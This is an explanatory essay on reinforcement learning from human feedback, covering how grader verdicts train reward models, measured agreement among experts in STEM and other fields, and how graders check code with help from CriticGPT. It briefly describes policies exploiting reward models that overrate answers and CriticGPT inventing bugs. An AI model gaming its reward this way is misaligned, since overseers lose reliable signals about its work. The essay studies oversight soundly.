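# Why Code, Maths and Science Suit Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

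## What does a human grader's verdict do to a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular habit of answering questions well. In RLHF, which comes next, companies pay graders to compare answers and record which one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all gone through some version of this process.

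Researchers and companies often say that RLHF works best in code, maths and science because experts in those fields agree on what is correct. This explanation combines several claims, which are easier to separate after following one question through the whole process.

### One calculus question, from start to finish

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Asked for the area under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 3, it might find the antiderivative, x³/3, evaluate it at 3 and 0, subtract, and get the correct answer, 9. Another time it might follow the same steps but leave out the division by three and get 27. A grader reads both answers and prefers the first. The two answers and the grader's verdict form a preference pair, the basic unit of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

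In practice graders record a little more than that. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how the chip company NVIDIA collected over 40,000 such pairs, nearly 14,000 of them about code or STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Three to five graders judged each pair independently. Each either rated the pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or declared neither answer valid, then gave reasons in a sentence or two. Graders of STEM questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, and graders of code needed work experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Under these rules, a grader of the area question would presumably mark the correct answer "much better" and mention the missing division.

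The verdict does not change the language model yet. Developers combine it with many others to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model is usually built from a language model. Training adjusts it until the answers graders preferred tend to get higher numbers than the alternatives. It has no answer key, so it must learn what distinguishes the preferred answers from the text and the verdicts alone. Ideally, it learns something like whether the division by three is there, but it may also learn that preferred answers tend to be longer or tidier. Either way, it can then score any answer to any question, including those no grader will read.

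Developers then train the language model itself, now called the policy because it is treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The policy answers a new question, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. For illustration, a policy that used to include the division by three seven times in ten may, after enough rounds, include it nine times in ten. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy trained only to raise its score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

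So the verdict reaches the policy indirectly, and nobody tells the policy that the area is 9. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the others shown. If both answers to the area question had been wrong, the grader could still have preferred the one with the smaller error, and the policy could still have learned something from it.

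### Where the method came from

RLHF began with robots and games rather than mathematics. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a score. For example, a person can see whether a robot has scrambled an egg well, but it is unclear how to express that as a function of the robot's sensors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on these choices and trained the policy against it. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

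"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. Its reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make some errors even when the difference between two clips is obvious.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, training models to continue a passage in a particular style and to summarise articles. The researchers called the resulting summarisation models "smart copiers". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate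 and then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt (whatever the user types in). They used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts, without human judgements, in the final stage. Graders preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Very few of InstructGPT's training prompts were about STEM. Nearly 46% of the customer prompts used to train its reward model asked for generated text, such as a short story in which a bear makes friends with a seal, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code even though such prompts had been very rare in its training.

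For its first five years, RLHF was mostly used for tasks with no answer key, where people could recognise good work but not define it. This seems to conflict with the claim that RLHF works best where correctness is clearest. But those results are old, and developers have since recruited specialist graders for STEM and code, as NVIDIA did. In maths and programming, they now often let a program compute the reward from a known answer or a set of tests.

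### Convergent answers

The area under that curve, 9, is a convergent answer, meaning that competent experts working independently would all reach it.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who train models against automatic scoring (a service the company is winding down), includes much the same test. It advises developers to check whether conscientious experts, given only the instructions and information that the model gets, arrive at the same answers. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous and may need rewording. The guide's leading examples are medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages in case law, not maths. Whether experts agree seems to depend more on the question than on the subject. They would agree on the year the Second World War ended, which is a history question, but not on what to call a variable, which is a coding question.

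Other questions have no correct answer for graders to converge on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. The problem is worse for questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often give verdicts on such questions without holding a settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent graders from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

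The meaning of graders' agreement depends on the kind of question they were asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes verdicts that serve as evidence about a fact, verdicts that extend the designers' own preferences to new cases, and verdicts that carry authority because the graders represent the public. When graders supply evidence about a fact, their agreement suggests that they are converging on a real standard. When they represent the public, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a developer who treats their disagreement as error discards the information they were there to provide. The area question calls for evidence about a fact. Coyne reads InstructGPT as mostly a case of extending the designers' preferences, which its developers openly acknowledged.

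### The answer, the steps and the quality of the work

Experts who agree that the area in a maths problem is 9 may still disagree about the rest of a solution, so it helps to distinguish the final answer, the validity of each step, and the quality of the work.

The final answer is the simplest thing to check, because nobody has to read the solution. If the area should be 9, the grader only has to see whether the model answered 9. If a function should return the largest number in a list, the grader can run it on 3, 7 and 2 and see whether it returns 7.

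But a solution can reach the right answer by an invalid step. For example, a model might find the area under y = x² from 0 to 3 by taking the curve's height at x = 3, which is 9. The area is also 9, but at x = 4 the same method gives 16, while the true area is a little over 21. Similarly, a function meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero as its "largest so far" and replace it whenever it meets a larger number. It works for 3, 7 and 2, but for −4 and −1 it returns 0, which is not in the list. Experts who read either solution would agree that it is faulty, but they could not tell from a correct result alone. OpenAI warns developers that the training signal becomes too noisy if a lucky guess can earn a high reward.

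Competent people can disagree about which of two correct answers is better. One valid solution to the area question takes two lines with an antiderivative. Another takes a page to cut the region into thin strips and add up their areas. A working engineer will want the short one, while a teacher whose class has not yet met antiderivatives may well want the long one. Two correct functions for the largest number can also differ in their comments, names and layout. Wang and colleagues asked their code graders to judge whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles.

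A preference pair combines correctness and quality into one verdict. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the grader will presumably prefer the right one. If both are right, which ought to happen more often as models improve, the grader can judge only quality, and a verdict about maths may then be nearly as much a matter of taste as a verdict about an essay.

### The claim about STEM, taken apart

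*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by an AI researcher, claims that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how easily the results can be verified, a strong version of a common claim. It lists five properties that make a task verifiable: "everyone agrees what good solutions are", checking is quick, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality with little noise, and it can rank solutions by degree. Agreement and low noise are listed separately, so the essay doesn't imply that one brings the other. Its evidence is the record of past benchmarks, not a controlled experiment, and its maths and code examples use answer keys and test cases instead of graders.

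OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* similarly recommends tasks where human experts consistently agree and current models struggle. Companies that sell grading also repeat the idea. Mercor's *What is RLHF & how does it work?* warns that evaluators who disagree give the reward model a noisy signal, but it then recommends Mercor's own experts, so it shows little beyond the claim's popularity.

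The claim that code, maths and science suit RLHF has three parts: graders agree more in these fields than in others, their agreement makes the reward less noisy, and a less noisy reward makes models more accurate. Either of the first two could be true while the next is false.

Whether graders agree more on questions with convergent answers can be measured, but the result will depend on who the graders are. The definition of a convergent answer refers to competent experts, and a grader who cannot do the integral has to choose between 9 and 27 on some other basis, probably which answer sounds more confident. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and language models built preference data together, found the models more reliable than its human graders on maths and coding questions, partly because the graders were not experts in every subject. The project also sorted pairs into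 objective ones, with uncontroversial verdicts, and subjective ones. A language model working alone matched the original human verdicts on 75% of the objective pairs and 63% of the subjective pairs. This is consistent with graders agreeing more on objective questions, but it measures agreement between a model and people, not among people.

Graders who agree with each other seem likely to give a cleaner reward, but their agreement doesn't guarantee a useful one. InstructGPT's graders gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the verdicts of the graders they had trained on 72.4% of the time. Disagreement among graders may have limited the reward models, but two similar figures from one project cannot establish that. Graders can also agree about the wrong thing. If every grader favours the longer solution, their verdicts will be consistent and the reward model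 will learn to measure length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. And if every answer a model gives to a hard problem is equally wrong, the experts will agree completely, but their verdicts will contain nothing to learn from.

Even a perfect reward model can only strengthen what the policy already does some of the time. If a problem requires dividing by three and the policy never does so, there is nothing to reinforce. OpenAI tells developers that this kind of training cannot improve a model that has a 0% success rate on a task.

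## Do experts agree more about code, maths and science than about other work?

The raw percentage of agreement is a misleading measure for testing whether experts agree more in these fields than elsewhere, because some agreement happens by chance. InstructGPT's graders agreed 72.6% of the time, but two graders choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time.

### Measuring agreement

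Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. If two graders judge the same 100 preference pairs and pick the same answer in 80 of them, their agreement is 80%. Cohen's kappa removes the part they could have reached by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both graders pick each option half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the usual interpretation that values above 0.6 are generally acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

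Chance agreement depends on how often each grader gives each verdict, so it isn't always 50%. Suppose two graders mark a strong model's maths answers as right or wrong, and each marks 90% of them right. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 80% would then give a kappa slightly below zero. The same 80% can therefore mean quite good agreement on preference pairs but no agreement beyond chance on a strong model's answers.

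### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement interests developers partly because it hints that the graders are right. For a question with two options, one of them right, it's possible to work out how strong the hint is. Say two graders must choose between 9 and 27 for the area under the curve, each is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability q², and also if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)², because there is only one wrong answer to choose. So:

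agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 73% means q is about 0.84, and 90% means about 0.95. The table gives a few more values, with the accuracy of a majority vote among three such graders.

| Agreement between two graders | Kappa, if chance is 50% | Accuracy of one grader | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% | 81% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% | 96% |
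| 90% | 0.80 | 95% | 99% |

This is encouraging for anyone collecting verdicts about maths, since fairly good graders could still show fairly mediocre agreement. But the accuracies the formula gives are close to a best case. If half the questions are so easy that every grader gets them right, and the other half so hard that every grader guesses, two graders will agree on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 75% overall. The formula then puts each grader's accuracy at 85%, when it is really 75%. Graders who share a misconception will also agree more often than their accuracy warrants.

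The formula has a second solution. Graders who are right only 16% of the time also agree 73% of the time, and nothing in their verdicts would distinguish them from good graders. If graders are asked which of two correct solutions reads better, q has no meaning, because neither choice is the right one.

### NVIDIA's figures

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference seems useful for comparing fields because it has separate groups of graders for general prompts, STEM and code. Scale AI, a company that supplies human data to AI developers, recruited and managed all three groups. Translated, a translation company, handled a fourth set of response pairs in languages other than English. In all, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

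Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements far more heavily than small ones. On their six-point scale, the penalty is small if one grader calls an answer "better" and another calls it "much better", and largest if each calls a different answer "much better". Agreement was nearly the same for all three kinds of prompt, at 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for STEM and 0.897 for code.

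Taken at face value, these figures contradict the claim, because the specialists who judged STEM and code agreed with each other no more than the graders of general prompts did.

But Wang and colleagues calculated the figures after removing much of the disagreement. They dropped every pair that any grader had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three scores closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five graders score a pair 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2, where a positive score favours the second answer and a negative score favours the first. The procedure keeps 3, 3 and 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a case of near-perfect agreement even though two of the five graders preferred the first answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the high kappas to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality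 control.

This kind of filtering leaves every field near the top of the scale, wherever it started. It would have hidden even a large initial difference in agreement between STEM graders and the others, in either direction. The figures are good evidence that the finished dataset is consistent, but they can't show whether experts agree more in some fields than in others.

Agreement was lower on the multilingual pairs, at 0.857, probably for reasons that have little to do with subject matter. The graders of these pairs gave many more verdicts near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained their graders differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced answers of more similar quality.

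### Verdicts before filtering

NVIDIA's previous dataset, HelpSteer2, gives some idea of how much the filtering affects measured agreement. Its filtered preference verdicts have a weighted kappa of 0.878. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.389 for the individual verdicts, including those on pairs that the public release left out for excessive disagreement. It reports 0.268 for MultiPref, another dataset, in which four graders judged each of 10,000 pairs.

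The two HelpSteer2 figures measure slightly different things. The 0.878 comes from graders who compared two answers directly. For the 0.389, each grader had scored the helpfulness of each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other. Inconsistency in either score affects the difference, so the method probably explains some of the gap. But MultiPref's graders did compare answers directly, and they agreed even less. Filtering presumably explains much of the gap between 0.3 or 0.4 and nearly 0.9, but the figures don't show exactly how much.

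Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why graders had disagreed. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting, vague prompts and personal taste also came up often. Outright errors in an answer were a factor in only 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They conclude that most disagreement comes from people wanting different things, and that reward models should not treat it as noise.

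Some of Zhang and colleagues' examples are scientific. One user had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and asked for an explanation, and the graders split over two answers pitched at different technical levels. Physicists would agree on what the thought experiment is, but they could still disagree about how much quantum mechanics to include for this user. Another disputed pair concerned an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, a topic in algebra. One answer brought in the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. Zhang and colleagues classified this disagreement under errors, and they note that graders can easily miss errors or weigh them differently.

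Neither unfiltered figure is split by field, but *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does give a split. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the same open-ended question. At least three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and ties were not allowed. Overall they agreed 71.4% of the time, very close to the rate for InstructGPT's graders. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.428.

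| Topic of the reports | Kappa | Rough percentage agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The percentages in the table are converted from kappa, assuming that graders chose each position on the screen about half the time, which is reasonable because the researchers randomised the order. By these estimates, graders agreed about six percentage points more often on science than on the arts, and most often on law. Lv and colleagues explain the pattern by how verifiable the topics are. That explanation would put law with science, because a reader can look up whether a regulation exists and what it requires.

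The study might understate how much experts agree about science, for two reasons. First, before grading began, people and a language model removed reports with evident factual errors and kept only the two best for each question. Scientists would presumably agree most easily about factual errors, and here they had few to spot. Second, the researchers rotated graders across questions, so a report about chemistry may well have gone to people who weren't chemists. The six-point advantage for science is therefore best read as the gap when both reports are decent and the judges are educated generalists.

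### Asking a narrower question

If graders disagree because they want different things, a developer can tell them what to look for. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) tried this at Meta when they built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for models that judge answers to questions about images. They hired experts through a recruitment company at $250 an hour, including specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 university subjects. Three experts judged each item. For general questions, they said whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. For maths and specialist knowledge, they read one solution that had reached the right final answer and said whether all of it, including the reasoning, was correct.

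In early trials, all three experts gave the same verdict on correctness 61% of the time. Some objected to things that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a photograph was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to ask only about major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. Unanimity then rose to 75%. Because unanimity among three is harder to reach than agreement between two, these figures correspond to pairs of experts agreeing about 74% of the time before the change and 83% after it. Under the same independence assumption as before, each expert's accuracy would have risen from roughly 85% to 91%, with no change in the graders or the field.

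The correctness verdicts combine general and specialist questions, so they don't show whether the mathematicians agreed more than the rest. For code, the researchers used no graders. They used correct and incorrect programs from existing datasets, and a score for how closely the output of a model's code matched the target image.

Better instructions can raise agreement outside STEM too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students separately classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same written definitions. Clarifying vague definitions raised agreement. They also warn that a rule such as counting how often a keyword appears would produce nearly perfect agreement but might reveal little about the concept the researchers had in mind.

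Rubrics go further by splitting one broad verdict into many small ones. In *ProfBench*, another NVIDIA project, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 difficult tasks. The graders then marked whether a model's report met each criterion. One criterion for a finance task was whether the report stated that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. On 1,127 such verdicts, the original grader and two others with the same expertise reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, more than twice the kappa for the research reports.

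That is about as high as agreement among people gets, and half of the tasks came from business. But it doesn't mean that financiers agree about what makes a good investment memo, because the person who wrote the rubric had already decided that the liquidity policy mattered, and the graders only had to check whether the report mentioned it. Some of the disagreement had come up earlier, while the criteria were being drafted, when reviewers sent back 41.4% of them for improvement at least once.

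Financial modelling gives a similar result. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), three experts used rubrics to mark 460 judgements about financial models that AI agents had built. They agreed 89.4% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. The researchers received only summary statistics for these results, so they could not check individual items. An AI judge's agreement with the experts' consensus on the same cases fell from 91% on the most mechanical items to 83% on valuation, where an analyst has to decide what a company is worth. Agreement can therefore vary within a single field, depending on how much judgement an item calls for.

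### Three psychiatrists

Qualified experts can still disagree when they have careful instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes with a detailed rubric, each psychiatrist rated every answer on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

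Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.4 conventionally count as poor. Even for correctness, which the rubric defined as conformity with clinical evidence, it was 0.204. Some of the widest disagreements were over answers about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want the experts to agree.

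These numbers aren't directly comparable with the kappas above. The intraclass correlation falls when the answers are all of similar quality, because there is little real difference to detect. The version used here also counts consistent differences in strictness between graders as disagreement, and one of the three was much stricter than the others. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on the boundaries scale, which rates how well an answer makes clear the limits of an AI system.

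In interviews, the psychiatrists each gave sensible reasons for their ratings. The strict one gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a model has no access to information about a user's culture or circumstances. Another first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never ask again.

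Comparing answers in pairs would remove part of the disagreement, because a strict grader and a lenient one can still rank two answers the same way. But the psychiatrist who put safety first and the one who worried about people closing the chat might well choose differently every time between a cautious, impersonal reply and a warmer one that takes a small risk. Adding more psychiatrists would give a more precise estimate of how the profession divides, but it would not remove the division. With only three participants, the study can't show how common each outlook is, but it does show that a medical qualification and a shared rubric aren't enough to guarantee agreement.

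Agreement is also low when people judge writing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), graders comparing the psychological depth of model-written text agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure on which 0 means chance level, was 0.070. The results suggest that each grader was fairly consistent but that graders gave different weight to different qualities.

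Experts don't always agree more about science than about creative writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on human agreement from earlier research. Experts applying pass-or-fail tests to creative writing reached kappas between 0.27 and 0.39 on qualities such as plot structure and pacing. People checking factual claims against evidence reached 0.68, but reviewers of scholarly manuscripts averaged 0.17 across 48 studies, lower than the judges of creative writing. The question of whether a paper is significant and novel enough to publish has no single answer, or at least none that reviewers can find by reading the manuscript.

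### When the experts don't know

A hard science question can have a single correct answer that most experts fail to reach. GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, provides a rare measure of how often this happens, because people other than the question writers attempted the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field chose the correct option 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with free use of the web.

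With four options, two experts can both be wrong and still disagree. If each is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will give the same answer about 46% of the time, for a kappa of roughly 0.28. The judges of creative writing had similar agreement on some of their harder scales. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and real experts probably agree somewhat more because they find the same questions easy. Still, it shows that having a correct answer doesn't guarantee close agreement. The people outside the field would be close to useless as graders here, and would presumably favour whichever answer sounded more convincing.

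Unlike GPQA's experts, graders usually see the model's working as well as its final choice, and following a solution is often easier than finding one. If the model shows no working, though, the grader has to solve the problem to judge the answer.

Researchers often use a subset called GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The experts agree perfectly on this subset because its creators chose the questions that way. This filtering makes the experts' verdicts more trustworthy, much as it does in HelpSteer3, but it also means that Diamond can't be used to estimate how often two scientists would agree on a new hard question.

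### How much of the claim survives

Agreement depends more on the kind of question than on the field. Competent graders agree more when they judge whether something checkable is right than when they choose the better of two acceptable answers. Code, maths and science supply many checkable questions, so a developer who collects verdicts there without choosing the questions carefully will probably get somewhat more agreement than one who collects them about poetry. The most direct evidence is the gap Lv and colleagues found between science and the arts, which is modest and comes from written reports, not programs or proofs. There is little unfiltered evidence about code and maths, so the common belief that agreement is highest there rests more on what those subjects are like than on measurements of graders.

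Experts' higher agreement on code, maths and science can also shrink or disappear when the problems are so hard that experts get them wrong, or when both answers are correct. Lawyers and financiers can agree as much as scientists, or more, if the question is narrow enough. A developer who wants consistent verdicts would therefore do better to ask graders separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is well written, and to check that they can judge correctness, than to choose a subject for its reputation.

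## How do graders check code?

Graders can run code and see what happens, which they can't do with most other work they judge. But running a program shows only whether it works on the inputs the grader tries. The grader still has to choose those inputs, look for faults that ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal, decide whether another programmer could follow the code, and combine all of this into one verdict.

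### From the request to the verdict

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. A model gives two answers. The first has comments:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the average of a list, or 0 if the list is empty."""
    # Add up the numbers and divide by how many there are
    result = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

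    # An empty list has no average, so return 0
    return result if numbers else 0
```

The second has none:

```python
def average(x):
    if not x: return 0
    return sum(x)/len(x)
```

The grader starts with the request. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told graders to skip some requests, such as those that depend on a web page or file the model can't open. For the rest, the grader has to note everything the user wanted, which here is the average and a 0 for an empty list.

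Next, the grader can run the code. Given the numbers 2, 4 and 9, both functions return 5. People who compare code care a lot about whether it runs. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which presents a method for testing coding agents on real requests, counts the concerns in people's written reasons for preferring one piece of code to another. Whether the code ran and was easy to set up came up in 33.8% of cases, and the clarity of the solution in 12.3%. Not every grader runs the code, though. Wang and colleagues' published guidelines don't mention running it.

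One run is not enough to judge a change to a large program. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) had three professional developers check an automatic judge's verdicts on code written by AI agents. For each task, they compared the problem description, a known good fix, the agent's fix and the logs from running it, which took about an hour on average. A second researcher then judged 48 of the same cases without seeing the developers' decisions, and only one of those decisions turned out to be wrong. The agreement was very close, but the developers had much more evidence than most graders get.

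Graders then check edge cases, which are unusual but legitimate inputs. The obvious one for the averaging functions is the empty list. The commented function crashes on it because it tries to divide by the list's length, which is zero, before its last line checks whether the list is empty. The uncommented function checks first and correctly returns 0.

The averaging functions raise no real security concerns, but many coding requests do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". A path in a different folder called "/safedir_private" begins with the same characters, so the function would open files there too. A grader who tried one file inside "/safedir" and one in an unrelated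 folder would see the function behave correctly both times. To find the fault, the grader has to think about how someone might get around the check.

Graders check readability next, and published instructions give it a lot of weight. HelpSteer3's code graders had to consider comments and coding style. *CritiQ* (2025), which used people's preferences to work out what makes good training data, told graders to favour Python files that were well structured, well commented and useful to beginners, and listed being "too simple" as a sign of low quality. The uncommented averaging function would do badly under either set of instructions.

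Researchers can also study readability separately from correctness. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 experts compared pairs of Python solutions that solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments. Three experts judged each pair. Neither choice is a mistake, so any disagreement reflects preference.

Finally, the grader compares the two answers. Wang and colleagues told graders to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity mattered only as tie-breakers. Graders were to call an answer "much better" if it was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake. If both were correct but one was significantly clearer, they were to call it only "better". Graders then explained their choice in 10 to 50 words.

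A grader who only reads the code will probably conclude that both functions work, since the commented one describes the right behaviour for an empty list and appears to check for it. This grader would call the commented function "better" and mention its clear comments. A grader who runs both on an empty list would call the uncommented function "much better" and mention that the other one crashed. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, those verdicts are −2 and 3.

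If three of five graders only read the code, they might each give a score of −2, while the two who ran it each give 3. HelpSteer3's filter keeps the three closest scores, so it would discard the two correct ones and record perfect agreement in favour of the function that crashes. High agreement among code graders is therefore reassuring only if they tested the code.

The reasons HelpSteer3's graders wrote give a rough idea of what they paid attention to. Wang and colleagues counted how many of these reasons contained words such as "accurate", "error" or "missing", which they took as signs of concern about correctness.

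| Share of reasons with words about | General prompts | STEM | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Coherence and clarity | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Length and detail | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% |

Code graders mentioned correctness only slightly more often than graders of general prompts, and they mentioned length and detail more often than both other groups. Wang and colleagues think this is because they told the code graders to look at comments. Counting words misses reasons phrased in other ways, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, the counts suggest that a preference between two pieces of code often has as much to do with presentation as with whether the code works.

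### Bugs that experienced graders miss

Graders miss many bugs even when they can run the code. McAleese and his colleagues at OpenAI investigated whether language models could help. They used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to read a question and an answer and write a critique, quoting parts of the answer and commenting on each. Graders rated these critiques instead of ordinary answers.

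A grader who couldn't find a bug also couldn't tell whether a critique had found it. So the researchers paid graders to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The graders were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. They then rated critiques of the altered code, already knowing what the critiques should mention.

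The researchers tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own errors that a grader had noticed during ordinary training work. For comparison, graders from the pool used to train ChatGPT critiqued the same code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. Other graders then compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them.

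On natural bugs, graders preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues think the models did better mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. The next most important reason was that human reviewers sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of some bugs. McAleese and colleagues accept that some programmers could surely beat the models, but the people in the study were typical of those whose verdicts trained ChatGPT.

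CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. In the "/safedir" example, it found the real security fault but exaggerated other issues, such as the function opening files only for reading. Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to contain more false ones. This could be a serious problem if a grader trusts the critique and marks down a correct answer.

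To see whether people could filter out the false claims, the researchers gave some graders CriticGPT's critique as a first draft. The graders often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques by people working alone. Graders preferred the combined critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from CriticGPT's 63%.

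McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that a grader had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second grader rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

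These two percentages are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the 24% group as suspicious. A second grader might have marked down more than 6% of those answers even without help. But the exercise found hundreds of errors that the original graders had missed.

In another experiment, critiques made no significant difference to how accurately graders chose between two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Graders had 20 minutes and could not run the code, and their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce even one correct solution.

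The study also has some bearing on whether agreement among graders improves the reward. Graders agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug than on which of two critiques was better overall. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs, where graders had no known bug to refer to and agreed less, were much worse at finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement produced a worse reward model. That fits the usual argument about STEM, but they measured the difference in bug-finding with GPT-4 instead of people, and removing the inserted bugs also changed the training data in other ways.

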